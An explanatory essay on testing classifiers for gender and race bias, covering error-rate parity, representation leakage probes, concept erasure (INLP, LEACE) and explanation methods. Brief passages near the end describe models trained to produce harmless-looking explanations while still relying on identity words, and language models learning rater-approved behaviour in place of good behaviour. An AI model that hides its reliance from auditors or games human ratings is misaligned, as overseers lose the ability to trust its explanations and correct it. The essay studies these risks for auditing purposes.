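Both error rates for men now match those for women, so the adjusted screener passes the test that the original failed. The original rates didn't show whether the screener used gender, but the adjusted screener does use it, since a man with an acceptable CV has a 26% chance of rejection that a woman with the same CV doesn't face.

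Engineers still use this approach. *BiMi Sheets* (2025), a set of fact sheets about mitigation methods, describes error-parity, a tool that equalises error rates by setting a separate threshold for each group.

#### When training produces the same effect

A classifier can learn to offset one effect of group membership with another even if nobody intends it to. Zhang and Bareinboim (2018) split an error-rate gap into three parts in *Equality of Opportunity in Classification*. The direct part comes from the classifier's use of the protected attribute, the indirect part from features that the attribute influences, and the spurious part from features that are merely correlated with it. The parts add up to the gap, so they can cancel out and leave the error rates equal.

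Three classifiers were trained on simulated data. The first had no fairness constraint, the second was constrained to halve the FPR gap, and the third was constrained to halve each part of the gap. The table shows the results in percentage points, with the last column calculated from the others.

| Training | Accuracy | FPR gap | Direct part | Other two parts together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 90.4% | −47.6 | +38.1 | −85.7 |
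| Gap halved | 90.4% | −23.8 | +62.0 | −85.8 |
| Each part halved | 90.1% | −23.8 | +19.1 | −42.9 |

The gap halved, but its indirect and spurious parts did not change. The whole improvement came from a stronger direct effect in the opposite direction, so the classifier relied on the protected attribute more than before. A tester who checked only accuracy and the gap would have concluded that the mitigation had fully succeeded.

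The effect was much smaller on real data from COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend. In a version without prior convictions, the direct effect of race was 1.5 points when the classifier was trained to keep the gap in false positive rates within one point, compared with −6.6 points without that constraint. All these estimates also depend on assumptions about what causes what.

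Toxicity filters show a similar pattern, again on a small scale. Chen and colleagues found that an ordinary filter correctly passed harmless comments about women more often than those about men, by 1.3 percentage points. Discarding some training comments to balance the data reduced this difference to 0.4 points but made the filter more sensitive to gender words. Swapping male words for female ones raised the false positive rate by 0.7 points before the balancing and by 1.3 points after it.

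### Two lenders with identical statistics

More data can't solve this problem. Hardt and colleagues prove this by constructing two situations with the same statistics but different roles for the protected attribute. The following version uses two lenders that predict who will repay a loan.

The first lender has each applicant's financial record, which is related to race only because repayment is related to race. Race also helps predict repayment, so the most accurate score adds one number for the record and another for race. The second lender knows each applicant's income. Repayment depends only on income, so the most accurate score is the income itself, even though incomes differ between races.

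| | First lender | Second lender |
|---|---|---|
| Most accurate score | Financial record + race | Income |
| Best score with equal error rates | Financial record | Income − race |

Race is coded as +1 for one group and −1 for the other. Hardt and colleagues choose the probabilities so that race, repayment and both scores have the same joint distribution for the two lenders. The most accurate scores therefore have the same gap for both lenders, although only the first lender uses race. The corrected scores have no gap for either lender, although only the second lender uses race to compute them.

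No test based on labels, groups and scores can distinguish these lenders, however large the sample. Even data on every feature wouldn't be enough without some knowledge of what the features mean or what causes them. *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (2017) similarly concludes that criteria based only on observed data can't determine whether a protected attribute directly influences a prediction.

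### Use that the test data do not reveal

A test can also miss the use of gender if the test set lacks the relevant words. For example, the network that De-Arteaga and colleagues trained on scrubbed text gave "she" extra attention, but testing it on scrubbed biographies can't show this because the word never appears there. The gap on ordinary CVs could be quite different. Old test data can have the same weakness. Biographies from 2014 to 2018 probably contain few pronoun labels such as "(she/her)", which some applicants now put next to their names.

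Scrubbing also leaves other signs of gender in the text. The network's attention to "women" rose even in occupations with little or no TPR gap. Its attention to "wife" and "husband" also rose, but by less. De-Arteaga and colleagues concluded that "using gender information does not necessarily lead to a TPR gender gap". They suggest the network may use gender to separate similar occupations with different shares of women, such as physicians and surgeons.

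The conclusion is correct, as the invented surgeons show, but attention weights are weak evidence that this network used gender. The attention formula gives every word a weight above zero, so only the size of a weight is informative. Even a large weight doesn't prove that the word affected the prediction, because the last part of the network may not use what the word contributes. The network also processes each word together with its neighbours, so attention to "women" in "women's health" could reflect a medical speciality instead of the author's gender. A more direct test would be to delete the word and check whether the prediction changes.

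### A gap without any use of gender

Now suppose the CV screener accepts a CV if and only if it contains the phrase "led a team", which appears in the CVs of 80% of qualified men and 60% of qualified women. The TPR gap is −20 points, although the screener uses no name, pronoun or other explicit sign of gender and always makes the same decision for a man and a woman with the same CV.

Real classifiers can behave similarly. When Chen and colleagues set the weights of all the listed gender words to zero, most occupations still had a gap. Such gaps are hard to interpret, mainly because it isn't clear whether the remaining words are legitimate evidence of an occupation or indirect signs of gender.

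#### Whether the phrase is a proxy

The phrase "led a team" determines the screener's decision but predicts gender poorly. Given equal numbers of qualified men and women, someone who guessed "man" whenever the phrase appeared and "woman" otherwise would be right 60% of the time. The case for calling the phrase a proxy for gender is stronger if managers give men more chances to lead. A woman may then lack the phrase because of her gender, and the screener passes that disadvantage on. This would make the decision unfair to her under Kusner and colleagues' definition of counterfactual fairness.

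The opposing view is that a screener for a management post should look for signs of leadership, such as the phrase "led a team", even if the phrase is related to gender. *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (2024) notes that many features can predict a protected attribute without a model using them to do so. *What is Proxy Discrimination?* (2022) examines a stricter definition, under which a feature is a proxy only if the model uses it because of its link to the attribute. By that definition, "led a team" isn't a proxy if the screener learned to use it because it identifies good managers.

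Both sides can agree on everything the screener does but disagree about whether it is acceptable for gender to affect a decision through leadership experience. Several causal definitions of fairness leave that choice to people. *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* allows a protected attribute to influence a decision through a "resolving" variable, one that someone has judged acceptable. *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity* (2023) makes a similar exception for business necessity. *Proxy Non-Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (2017) formally defines proxy use but leaves the question of whether a particular use is inappropriate to a separate judgement.

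A tester can still use data to inform the judgement, by checking whether the phrase predicts good management among women alone and among men alone. If it does, it carries information about the job and isn't just a stand-in for gender. If it predicts good management only when the two groups are combined, it is probably a proxy for gender. But even a legitimate feature can be a worse guide for one group. This screener misses 40% of qualified women and 20% of qualified men, so the company should look for other evidence of leadership that would identify the women it misses.

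### What follows if nobody can predict the attribute

A test of the representation can, in principle, support a conclusion about error rates. Elazar and Goldberg offer a proof for data like theirs, where each group makes up half of the examples with each true label. The first part of the proof has three steps:

1. Suppose the representation H gives no information about the protected attribute Z. Knowing H then leaves the chance of each group at 50%, so Z and H are independent.
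2. The classifier calculates its prediction Ŷ from H alone.
3. Ŷ is therefore independent of Z as well, which is demographic parity.

This part is sound, but Elazar and Goldberg's next claim, that equalized odds must follow too, is not. Because half of each group's examples are positive, demographic parity means that the TPR and FPR have the same sum for both groups. One group can still have a higher TPR if its FPR is lower by the same amount, so the equal sums don't support their conclusion that the TPRs must be equal and the FPRs must be equal.

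Suppose a sentiment classifier's representation is a single number, its final answer of 1 for positive or 0 for negative.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| TPR | 80% | 60% |
| FPR | 20% | 40% |
| Share predicted positive | 50% | 50% |

A probe that receives only this number can't guess the group better than chance, yet the TPRs differ by 20 points. A formula in *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget* (2026) shows how the difference disappears. If π is the share of a group whose true label is positive, then

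difference in share predicted positive = π_A × TPR gap + (1 − π_A) × FPR gap + (π_A − π_B) × (TPR_B − FPR_B)

In this example, the first two terms, 0.5 × 0.20 and 0.5 × (−0.20), cancel, and the third is zero because both groups have the same share of positive labels.

The proof holds under the stronger condition that the attribute can't be predicted from the representation among examples with the same true label. The three steps then apply separately to the positive and negative examples, which gives equal TPRs and equal FPRs. In balanced data, demographic parity also follows. De-Arteaga and colleagues argue similarly that if the scrubbed biographies of women and men in an occupation had the same distribution, every classifier that used only those biographies would have equal TPRs for women and men in that occupation. But they could still predict gender from scrubbed biographies much better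 than chance, so their data don't meet this condition.

#### Why balanced data matter

In the CV example, 25% of the women and 50% of the men are qualified. Suppose a representation contained no information about gender, either among all applicants or within the qualified and unqualified groups. The first two terms of the formula would then be zero, and so would the difference in the share accepted. The third term would have to be zero too:

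(0.25 − 0.50) × (TPR − FPR) = 0

This is possible only if the TPR equals the FPR, so the screener accepts qualified and unqualified people equally often and is useless. Matsui Smola and Smola prove more generally that when the share of positive labels differs between groups, features that carry no information about the group, overall or within either class, also carry no information about the label. Without making the features useless, an engineer with such data can at best remove part of the information about gender, or remove it only within each class.

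#### Why the proof does not run backwards

The proof starts with the whole representation and ends with the prediction, which contains only a small part of the representation's information. Equal error rates describe only the prediction. If one number in the representation recorded gender perfectly and the predictor didn't use it, the error rates could be equal even though any probe would find gender. In the example of the invented surgeons, the predictor does use the gender information in the representation, and the TPRs are still equal.

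A true TPR gap within an occupation does show that the classifier's representation contains some information about gender among people in that occupation, because the repaired proof rules out a gap without such information. But that information may be no more than the presence of "led a team", so the gap doesn't prove that the classifier uses gender in any objectionable way.

In practice, it is also hard to establish that nobody can predict the attribute from a representation. Elazar and Goldberg's experiments show how difficult it is to produce a representation that prevents this prediction.

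### When equal error rates are still the right goal

The harm done by a classifier's mistakes is sometimes more important than whether it uses gender. A qualified woman whom the screener wrongly rejects loses her chance of an interview whether or not her gender affected the decision. Equal error rates are a reasonable goal when the mistakes themselves do the harm and the true labels are reliable.

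Using a protected attribute can help the protected group. A toxicity filter that recognises African-American English might correctly classify a friendly word that it would otherwise flag as an insult. Preventing the filter from using dialect could lead to more wrongly deleted comments.

Hardt and colleagues estimated what equal error rates would cost a lender, using 301,536 US credit scores from 2003. A single cutoff for everyone earned 99.3% of the maximum profit, but among people who would have repaid, Black people were much less likely to qualify than White or Asian people. Equal opportunity, which used a different cutoff for each race, earned 92.8%. Equalized odds earned 80.2%, because it limited the lender's accuracy for every group to its accuracy for the group it predicted worst. To give all reliable borrowers the same chance of qualifying, a lender would have to use race deliberately.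 Hardt and colleagues recommend investing in better features and more data first, and adjusting thresholds only when that is no longer possible.

In the United States, the Civil Rights Act of 1991 bars employers from using different cutoff scores for men and women on employment tests. An employer that must ignore gender, or has promised applicants that it will, needs evidence other than equal error rates to show that its classifier does not use gender.

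Which error rate to equalise depends on which mistake does the most harm. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) suggests equal false negative rates for a screening test that leads to a second look, because anyone the test misses doesn't get one. For a decision to detain someone, it suggests equal false positive rates, because each false positive is a person in custody who would not have committed a crime.

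## Testing whether the attribute can be read from the model's representations

Error rates are computed from a classifier's output. To find out whether a CV screener could be using gender, a tester can instead examine the representation that the predictor receives, which is its only source of information about the applicant. If nothing in the representation indicates gender, the predictor can't use gender, but it is difficult to show that nothing does.

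### How to run a leakage test

The test that Elazar and Goldberg used has five steps:

1. Finish training the classifier, including any mitigation, and freeze it.
2. Run the encoder on a large set of texts with group labels, and save the representations.
3. Train a new probe to predict the group from these representations alone.
4. Test the probe on texts that neither the classifier nor the probe has seen, with equally many members of each group in every class.
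5. Compare the probe's accuracy with 50%.

The balance in step 4 matters because the representation is supposed to contain the task label. In some of Elazar and Goldberg's experiments, one group wrote 80% of the positive tweets and the other wrote 80% of the negative ones. A probe that recovered only sentiment could guess the group correctly 80% of the time, so they trained and tested their probes on balanced data. On the ordinary Bias in Bios test set, a probe's accuracy should be compared with 62% instead of 50%, because gender can be guessed from occupation alone with 62% accuracy.

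With 10,000 test texts, an accuracy above about 51% is unlikely to be luck. An accuracy well below 50% also suggests leakage, because reversing the probe's guesses would raise it well above 50%.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training builds a kind of leakage test into the training itself. A second network, the adversary, learns to predict the protected attribute z from the representation h(x), while the encoder learns to make the adversary fail. Write L for the loss, a number that grows as predictions get worse. The two sides then have these goals:

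adversary: minimise L(adv(h(x)), z)

encoder and predictor: minimise L(c(h(x)), y) − λ × L(adv(h(x)), z)

The first term in the second line rewards correct predictions of the task label y. The minus sign rewards the encoder when the adversary does badly, and λ sets the weight of that reward.

Elazar and Goldberg used adversarial training to try to hide race from a sentiment classifier for tweets. After 50 passes through the training data, the adversary was right 49.0% of the time, about chance level. They then froze the encoder and trained a new probe of the same design on the same tweets, and it was right 56.0% of the time. On 166,000 tweets not used in the adversarial training, a probe reached 59.7%.

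The same thing happened with other tasks and attributes. In the "mention" task, the classifier predicts whether a tweet originally mentioned another user.

| Task | Attribute | Probe's accuracy, ordinary training | Probe's accuracy, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Race | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Mention | Race | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Mention | Gender | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Mention | Age | 59.4% | 57.3% |

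Adversarial training removed more than half of the probe's advantage over guessing in the first case and less than a fifth of it in the third. The adversary's own accuracy was around 50% in all four cases, so it doesn't show whether the information is gone. The probe probably does better because it is trained on a finished encoder, while the adversary and encoder keep changing together and the encoder only has to keep the current adversary from predicting the attribute. Elazar and Goldberg also considered whether the encoder had removed the attributes from its representations of the training tweets and merely failed to generalise. But probes could still recover the attributes from those representations, with accuracies between 58.1% and 64.3%.

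Stronger adversaries helped only a little. Using five adversaries at once reduced the leakage of race to 54.8%, but with ten adversaries, or with λ raised to 5, the classifier could no longer learn the sentiment task. No setting worked best across tasks, and none removed the leakage completely.

Even when the average leak is small, the attribute can be much easier to predict for some people than for others. The probes averaged 56% accuracy, but they did better on some tweets. When Elazar and Goldberg repeated the experiment ten times, at least nine of the ten probes agreed on 946 tweets, and they were right about 776 of them, or 82%. Many contained rare words or spellings, such as "Bestfrand", which the encoder had probably seen too few times in training to learn to hide.

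### Removing one direction at a time

Concept erasure leaves the encoder alone and edits its output. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced the best-known method, INLP. It uses linear probes, which multiply each number in the representation by a weight, add up the results and guess the group from the total. The method works like this:

1. Train a linear probe to predict gender from the representations.
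2. Subtract from each representation the part that the probe uses.
3. Train another linear probe on the edited representations, and repeat until a new probe does no better than guessing.
4. Retrain the classifier's last layer on the edited representations.

For a representation x and probe weights w, step 2 is

x′ = x − (x·w / w·w) × w

Suppose x is (3, 1) and w is (1, 1). The probe's total is 3 + 1 = 4, and w·w is 2, so the edit subtracts (4/2) × (1, 1) = (2, 2) and leaves (1, −1). The probe's total is now 1 − 1 = 0. The edit makes the total zero for every other text too, so this probe is useless for predicting the attribute.

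One round of removal is usually not enough, because many directions carry some information about gender. Ravfogel and colleagues tested this on the embeddings of strongly gendered words. After they removed ten directions chosen by hand, such as the difference between "woman" and "man", a linear probe could still identify the gender 80.7% of the time. Removing ten directions found by INLP reduced its accuracy to 54.4%.

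On Bias in Bios, 300 rounds of INLP on BERT representations reduced the RMS gap from 18.4 to 9.5 points and accuracy from 80.9% to 75.2%. Some of that accuracy loss may be unnecessary. In *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) removed a single direction from word embeddings, the difference between the average "female" and the average "male" embedding. This hid gender from linear probes as well as INLP did, and INLP needed 10 to 15 rounds. Removing further directions at random then reproduced INLP's other effects on the embeddings, so its later rounds seem to do little that is specific to gender.

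### LEACE and what its guarantee covers

*LEACE* (2023) presents a formula that does the whole job in one step. It rests on a mathematical fact: a linear probe trained in the usual way learns nothing about gender exactly when women and men have the same average representation. The formula makes the averages equal. In slightly simplified notation, it is

E′ = E − W⁻¹ P W (E − μ)

Here E is a representation and μ is the average of all representations. W rescales the representations so that they vary equally in every direction, P keeps only the component along the direction in which the two groups' averages differ, and W⁻¹ undoes the rescaling. For two groups, the formula removes at most one direction. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) describes LEACE as the edit of its type that achieves this goal with the smallest average squared change. An engineer needs gender labels to calculate W, P and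 μ, but can then apply the formula to people whose gender is unknown. A more precise variant moves each group's average separately, so a company would need to know every applicant's gender to use it.

The guarantee is exact but narrow. Suppose one number in a representation has these values for 200 people.

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Nurses | 90 people, value 8 | 10 people, value 0 |
| Surgeons | 10 people, value 18 | 90 people, value 10 |
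| Average | 9 | 9 |

Because the averages are equal, LEACE would leave this number unchanged, and logistic regression, the most common linear probe, would give it a weight of zero. But among nurses alone, or among surgeons alone, gender can be predicted perfectly from the number. A TPR gap compares women and men within one occupation, so this information could produce one.

Even across all 200 people, the rule "guess woman if the value is below 9" is right 90% of the time. The guarantee concerns the average loss that a probe minimises in training, so some cutoffs can still be accurate. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* similarly notes that some linear scores can still be informative, as measured by AUC, when the averages are equal.

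Ravfogel and colleagues knew that the attribute could leak within occupations, so in each round of INLP on the biographies they trained the probe only on people from one randomly chosen occupation. *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, from November 2026, also distinguishes erasure over a whole dataset from erasure within each class. According to *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026), another recent method, SPLINCE, meets the same condition as LEACE while preserving the covariance between the representation and the task label. That should help the classifier keep its accuracy, but the condition applies to the dataset as a whole, so the attribute can still leak within an occupation.

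#### A linear classifier can still reveal gender

Ravfogel and colleagues argue that protection against linear probes is enough if the classifier's last layer is also linear, but this doesn't follow when the classifier has three or more categories. Suppose a number x in the representation is 0 for every woman and either −1 or +1, equally often, for men, so that the averages for women and men are equal. Suppose also that the last layer scores three occupations as follows and picks the one with the highest score.

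| | Occupation A: −2x | Occupation B: 1 | Occupation C: 2x | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women (x = 0) | 0 | 1 | 0 | B |
| Men with x = −1 | 2 | 1 | −2 | A |
| Men with x = +1 | −2 | 1 | 2 | C |

The classifier assigns all the women and none of the men to occupation B, even though every score is linear. Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2023) examine this limit in *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*. Bias in Bios has 28 occupations, so such effects could arise in many ways, but the example doesn't show how often they occur in practice.

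### What non-linear probes recover

A small neural network can combine the numbers in a representation in ways that a linear probe can't. After Ravfogel and colleagues applied INLP to the gendered word embeddings, a linear probe was right 49.3% of the time, but a network with one hidden layer was right 85.0% of the time. After Haghighatkhah and colleagues' single projection, the corresponding network was right 81.6% of the time.

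The difference is even larger for biographies. *Shielded Representations* (Iskander, Radinsky and Belinkov, 2023) tested four erasure methods on Bias in Bios, using BERT without further training and a neural network as the probe. RLACE is a linear method that trains a probe and a projection against each other, and KCE extends it and is meant to remove some non-linear information.

| Method | Accuracy | RMS gap | Probe's accuracy on gender |
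|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.9% | 15.6 | 99.3% |
| INLP | 75.7% | 13.5 | 95.8% |
| RLACE | 79.8% | 13.5 | 98.6% |
| KCE | 78.2% | 13.7 | 97.4% |
| IGBP | 78.8% | 9.9 | 69.7% |

After INLP, RLACE or KCE, gender was still almost completely readable. IGBP, Iskander and colleagues' own method, follows the same steps as INLP but trains a neural network in each round. It then moves each representation towards the point where the network gives the two groups equal probability. With a linear probe in place of the neural network, this edit is identical to INLP's.

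The probe's 69.7% accuracy after IGBP is less alarming than it looks, because the test set was not balanced and a probe could get fairly close to 62% from occupation alone. Accuracy was 65.5% when Iskander and colleagues trained BERT on the occupation task before applying IGBP. However, the probe resembled the networks that IGBP had used for the removal, and a different kind of probe might find more information about the attribute.

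When BERT was trained on the task, INLP reduced the gap only from 13.5 to 12.7 points. In *BLIND*, Orgad and Belinkov (2022) found that INLP and RLACE each lowered it from 13.6 to 13.1 points, which was not statistically significant. They suggest that earlier papers reported larger improvements because they used unbalanced test sets. That is unlikely to explain the results for the TPR gap, which hardly changed when they balanced a test set in *Choose Your Lenses*. Training BERT on the task seems a better explanation, since Ravfogel and colleagues had left BERT unchanged.

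### Whether leakage and gaps agree

If nobody can predict gender within any occupation, the TPRs must be equal, by the proof in the previous section. But real methods still leak some information about gender, so it matters how large a TPR gap a given amount of leakage allows.

Take equal numbers of female and male nurses and use the classifier's own predictions as a probe: guess "woman" whenever the classifier predicts "nurse", and "man" otherwise. If the classifier recognises women more often, this probe's accuracy is

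½ × TPR(women) + ½ × (1 − TPR(men)) = ½ + ½ × TPR gap

The best possible probe must do at least as well, which means that

TPR gap ≤ 2 × (best probe's accuracy) − 1

If the best probe is right 56% of the time among nurses, the gap for nurses can't exceed 12 points. If it is right 95% of the time, the gap could be as large as 90 points. So a method that reduces leakage from 99% to 95% lowers the limit on the gap only from 98 points to 90. High leakage doesn't imply a large gap either, because the inequality sets only an upper limit.

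#### Evidence that they move together

*How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations* (Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov, 2022), which Orgad and Belinkov extended in *Choose Your Lenses*, provides the best evidence for agreement. The researchers trained occupation classifiers on the original biographies, balanced versions and a scrubbed version. They measured leakage by compression, which is how much shorter a record of everyone's gender can be when it is encoded using the representations. Unlike a probe's accuracy, this measure accounts for how much data and effort the probe needs.

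When Orgad and Belinkov measured compression on the biographies, differences in compression accounted for 57% of the variation in the sufficiency gap across classifiers (r² = 0.567). They then measured the compression of the same classifiers on WinoBias, the set of sentences about pronouns and occupations. There the r² was 0.025, and compression was not related to any of the task's other fairness metrics either. A leakage figure is therefore informative about a company's screener only if the tester measured it on texts like the company's CVs. Even the result on the biographies is a correlation across a small number of training methods, and sufficiency is one of the metrics that change most with the makeup of the test set.

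#### Evidence that they come apart

In *On the Interplay between Fairness and Explainability*, Brandl, Bugliarello and Chalkidis (2023) tested five mitigation methods on 10,000 biographies from five medical occupations. To measure leakage, they froze each model's encoder and trained a probe for gender on 3,000 biographies from other occupations. They measured performance by macro-F1, which combines TPR and precision for each occupation and averages the results across occupations.

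| Method | Probe's accuracy on gender | Difference in macro-F1 between women and men |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93.2% | 2.0 |
| Oversampling the rarer gender | 96.6% | 3.7 |
| Extra weight for the worst-performing groups | 98.2% | 2.2 |
| Penalty for overconfident predictions | 96.0% | 1.0 |
| Less weight for predictable examples (BLIND) | 96.2% | 1.9 |
| Neutral names, pronouns and titles | 65.4% | 4.2 |

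Four of the five methods made gender easier to read than it was with no mitigation. The only method that hid it, which replaced words such as "she" and "Mrs" with "they" and "Mx", had the largest difference in performance.

The leakage figures are striking, but the performance figures are weak evidence about which model is fairest. The test set has only 1,000 biographies, so each difference is uncertain by about 4 points either way. Using other occupations kept Brandl and colleagues' probe from inferring gender from the medical occupations, but Orgad and Belinkov's results suggest that this choice also weakens any link between leakage and performance. A balanced test set from the same occupations would have avoided both problems.

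Orgad and Belinkov designed BLIND for data without group labels. A second network learns to predict whether the classifier will get an example right, and training then gives less weight to examples for which this prediction is confident and correct. In their tests, gender became harder to read from the model's representations as they increased the strength of the method. Brandl and colleagues found the opposite, using a different model, different texts and a different measure of leakage. BLIND reduced leakage in Orgad and Belinkov's BERT classifier, but the RMS gap barely changed (13.6 points before, 13.7 after) and accuracy fell from 86.4% to 82.6%.

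In *Does Representational Fairness Imply Empirical Fairness?* (2022), Shen and colleagues compared a range of mitigation methods and concluded that representational fairness does not imply empirical fairness.

#### Faint signals

Some methods weaken the signs of gender without removing them. *How Far Can It Go?* (Tokpo, Delobelle and colleagues, 2023) trained a probe on the embeddings of openly gendered words, such as "she" and "man", and then applied it to stereotyped words, such as "nurse" and "engineer". If a language model had no stereotypes, the probe's predictions would match the stereotype half the time.

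One of the three methods tested, Sent-debias, subtracts a gender direction from the model's output. With the language model ALBERT, it made the probe much less confident, but the probe matched the stereotypes almost as often as before. A classifier can make up for a faint signal by giving it a larger weight. None of the three methods significantly improved the TPR gap on Bias in Bios by itself, whereas scrubbing the biographies or adding gender-swapped copies did. However, Sent-debias made the classifier's predictions change less in swap tests.

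### Readable information may go unused

Elazar and Goldberg's leakage results show that a classifier's decisions could depend on demographic attributes. Their conclusion that the decisions "likely condition on demographic attributes" is stronger than the results support, because the last layer may ignore the numbers that indicate the attribute. Leakage is a reason to investigate whether the classifier uses the attribute, but establishing that it does requires a further experiment.

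One test is to remove the attribute from the representations and see whether the classifier's predictions change. Haghighatkhah and colleagues describe a version called amnesic probing, in which researchers erase the attribute with INLP and then measure the model's performance on its task. Removing any 15 directions from a representation may change some predictions, so the test needs a control, which is to remove the same number of random directions and compare the two results. Haghighatkhah and colleagues recommend their single projection for amnesic probing because it disturbs less of the other information.

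Even with a control, the result can be ambiguous. If most nurses in the data are women, a direction that predicts gender will also help predict nursing. Removing it may then change the predictions because the classifier has lost information about the occupation. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) argue more generally in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that a probe tends to rely partly on features that are merely correlated with the attribute, so methods built on probes may remove the wrong information. Balanced data reduces this problem for gender and occupation, but other features may still be correlated with gender.

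### A failed probe doesn't prove absence

A probe may fail to detect an attribute that can still be read from the representation. After applying INLP to the gendered word embeddings, Ravfogel and colleagues tried to predict gender with a support vector machine with a radial kernel, a common non-linear classifier, and it did no better than chance. Iskander and colleagues later applied the same type of classifier to embeddings from the same collection, also after INLP, and it identified the gender 94.4% of the time. The papers don't explain the difference. Such classifiers are sensitive to their settings, and Iskander and colleagues note that protection against one kernel can fail against the same kernel with different settings.

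A probe can also fail because it had too little training data, or because the edit destroyed all other information along with gender. Each round of INLP removes a direction from the representation. Iskander and colleagues, citing Kumar and colleagues, report that enough rounds shrink the representation to nothing, which would leave neither gender nor occupation predictable from it. Papers should therefore report task accuracy alongside every leakage figure.

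A tester who wants to claim that an attribute is gone from the representations should try several kinds of probe, tune each as carefully as the classifier, and report the most successful. To check that the probes work, the tester can also run them on the unedited representations. The result still supports only a limited claim, such as "none of these five probes exceeded 52% on balanced, unseen biographies". If no better probe exists and that figure holds within each occupation, the inequality above implies that no TPR gap can exceed 4 points.

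### Explanations as evidence of use

Word-level explanations are a more direct approach that scores each word in a text by how much it contributed to the prediction. A high score for "she" would suggest that a CV screener used the applicant's gender, whatever else its representation contains.

Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, tested whether these scores can be trusted in hate speech detection. They took comments that mention a race, gender or religion, replaced the group with another, and measured bias in each prediction by how much the model's probability changed. They then calculated the importance of the identity words with 16 variants of explanation methods and checked whether high importance went with large changes in probability.

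Occlusion and some gradient methods did well. Occlusion deletes a word and records how much the prediction changes. These gradient methods calculate how sensitive the prediction is to tiny changes in a word's embedding, and they worked best when they ignored whether the word pushed the prediction up or down. Wang and colleagues used one such gradient score to split 4,000 predictions about race by the language model Qwen3-4B into halves. The average change in the swap test was 5.02 percentage points in the high-scoring half and 0.09 points in the other.

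Asking a language model whether a prediction was biased was much less reliable. Qwen3-4B labeled only 86 of the 4,000 predictions biased, and these had changed less in the swap test than the rest. A larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, flagged 399, which had changed by 4.42 points on average, compared with 2.35 for the others. The larger model did better than chance but missed most of the biased predictions.

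The explanations were much worse at comparing models. Wang and colleagues ranked ordinary and mitigated models by the average importance of identity words to see whether this would identify the least biased model. No explanation method did so as consistently as a plain swap test on a few hundred validation texts, and the swap test often takes less computing time. Neither approach could predict which model would have the smallest gaps in error rates. Mitigation probably changes how importance scores behave, so a score of 0.2 may not mean the same thing in different models.

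#### Models trained to look unbiased

An engineer can also train a model to give identity words low importance. Wang and colleagues did this by adding a penalty to the training loss:

L = L(task) + α × (average importance of the identity words)

The penalty often reduced real bias, especially differences in false negative rates, with little loss of accuracy. But the model might learn to produce harmless-looking explanations while still using the words. Wang and colleagues repeated their test on the penalised models and found that attention weights had become much less useful for finding biased predictions, while occlusion and most of the gradient methods that ignore direction still worked. However, these models had been trained to be fairer, and earlier studies show that developers can also use training to deliberately hide a model's reliance on sensitive features. An auditor who doesn't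 trust the developer should therefore prefer tests that change the text and record the new prediction.

Wang and colleagues measured the importance only of words on a fixed list, so their method, like a swap test, misses words that aren't on the list. A tester using occlusion can easily go beyond a list by deleting each word in turn to see which ones matter.

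## Training a classifier on a deliberate gender shortcut and testing its removal

Testers don't know in advance how much an ordinary classifier relies on gender, so they can't easily tell whether a test has missed something. Marks and colleagues avoided this problem by training a classifier that was almost certain to rely on gender, then trying to remove that reliance. They trained it only on male professors and female nurses from Bias in Bios, so gender perfectly predicted occupation in the training set.

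### The ambiguous set and the balanced set

Marks and colleagues call these training data the ambiguous set because two rules fit them perfectly. A classifier can learn to tell professors from nurses, as intended, or to tell men from women. They tested on a balanced set, with equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses, so the two rules give different answers for half of the people in it.

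The researchers ran each biography through Pythia-70M, a language model with 70 million parameters. They averaged the model's internal activations over the text and trained a linear classifier on the averages, without changing the language model itself.

On the balanced set, the classifier got the profession right 61.9% of the time overall but only 24.4% of the time in the worst of the four groups, far below the 50% expected from random guessing. When Marks and colleagues counted "nurse" as "woman" and "professor" as "man", its answers matched people's gender 87.4% of the time.

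These figures also reveal how the classifier treated people who fit the stereotype and people who don't. For a female nurse or a male professor, an answer that matches the profession also matches the gender. For a male nurse or a female professor, it matches one or the other but never both. With four groups of equal size, it follows that

average accuracy on female nurses and male professors = profession accuracy + gender accuracy − 50%

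average accuracy on male nurses and female professors = profession accuracy − gender accuracy + 50%

The classifier was 99.3% accurate on male professors and female nurses, the groups it was trained on, but only 24.5% accurate on female professors and male nurses. A test on only the first two groups would have found hardly any mistakes.

### Why the data cannot settle which rule is right

Most methods for removing a shortcut need some labelled examples in which the shortcut fails. Reweighting, for instance, would give more weight to female professors, but the ambiguous set has none. A tester also can't calculate a TPR gap on that set, because each occupation contains only one gender.

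Marks and colleagues treat this as the worst case of a problem that also arises outside fairness. In one of their examples, each class of data comes from a different source. If every X-ray of a sick patient came from one hospital and every X-ray of a healthy patient from another, a classifier could learn to recognise the hospital. Another example is a language model trained on human ratings. Good behaviour and behaviour that a rater approves of may earn the same rewards in training, so the ratings can't determine which the model learns. The difference could matter later, on tasks too hard for people to judge.

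They argue that a shortcut is a problem because nobody intended the classifier to use it, however well it predicts the labels. A repair should therefore let a person say which signals the classifier may use, even if no data distinguish those signals from the shortcut.

Few companies face such an extreme case. The full Bias in Bios dataset has tens of thousands of female professors. Marks and colleagues also trained a classifier on balanced data, and it reached 93.0% accuracy without any repair.

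### What "gender accuracy" measures

Half of the people in the balanced set are women, so the gender accuracy a is

a = ½ × P(Ŷ = nurse | woman) + ½ × P(Ŷ = professor | man)

The second probability is 1 − P(Ŷ = nurse | man), which gives

P(Ŷ = nurse | woman) − P(Ŷ = nurse | man) = 2a − 1

An accuracy of 87.4% therefore means that the classifier labelled women as nurses 74.8 percentage points more often than men. An accuracy of 54.0% means a difference of 8 points, and 50% means no difference.

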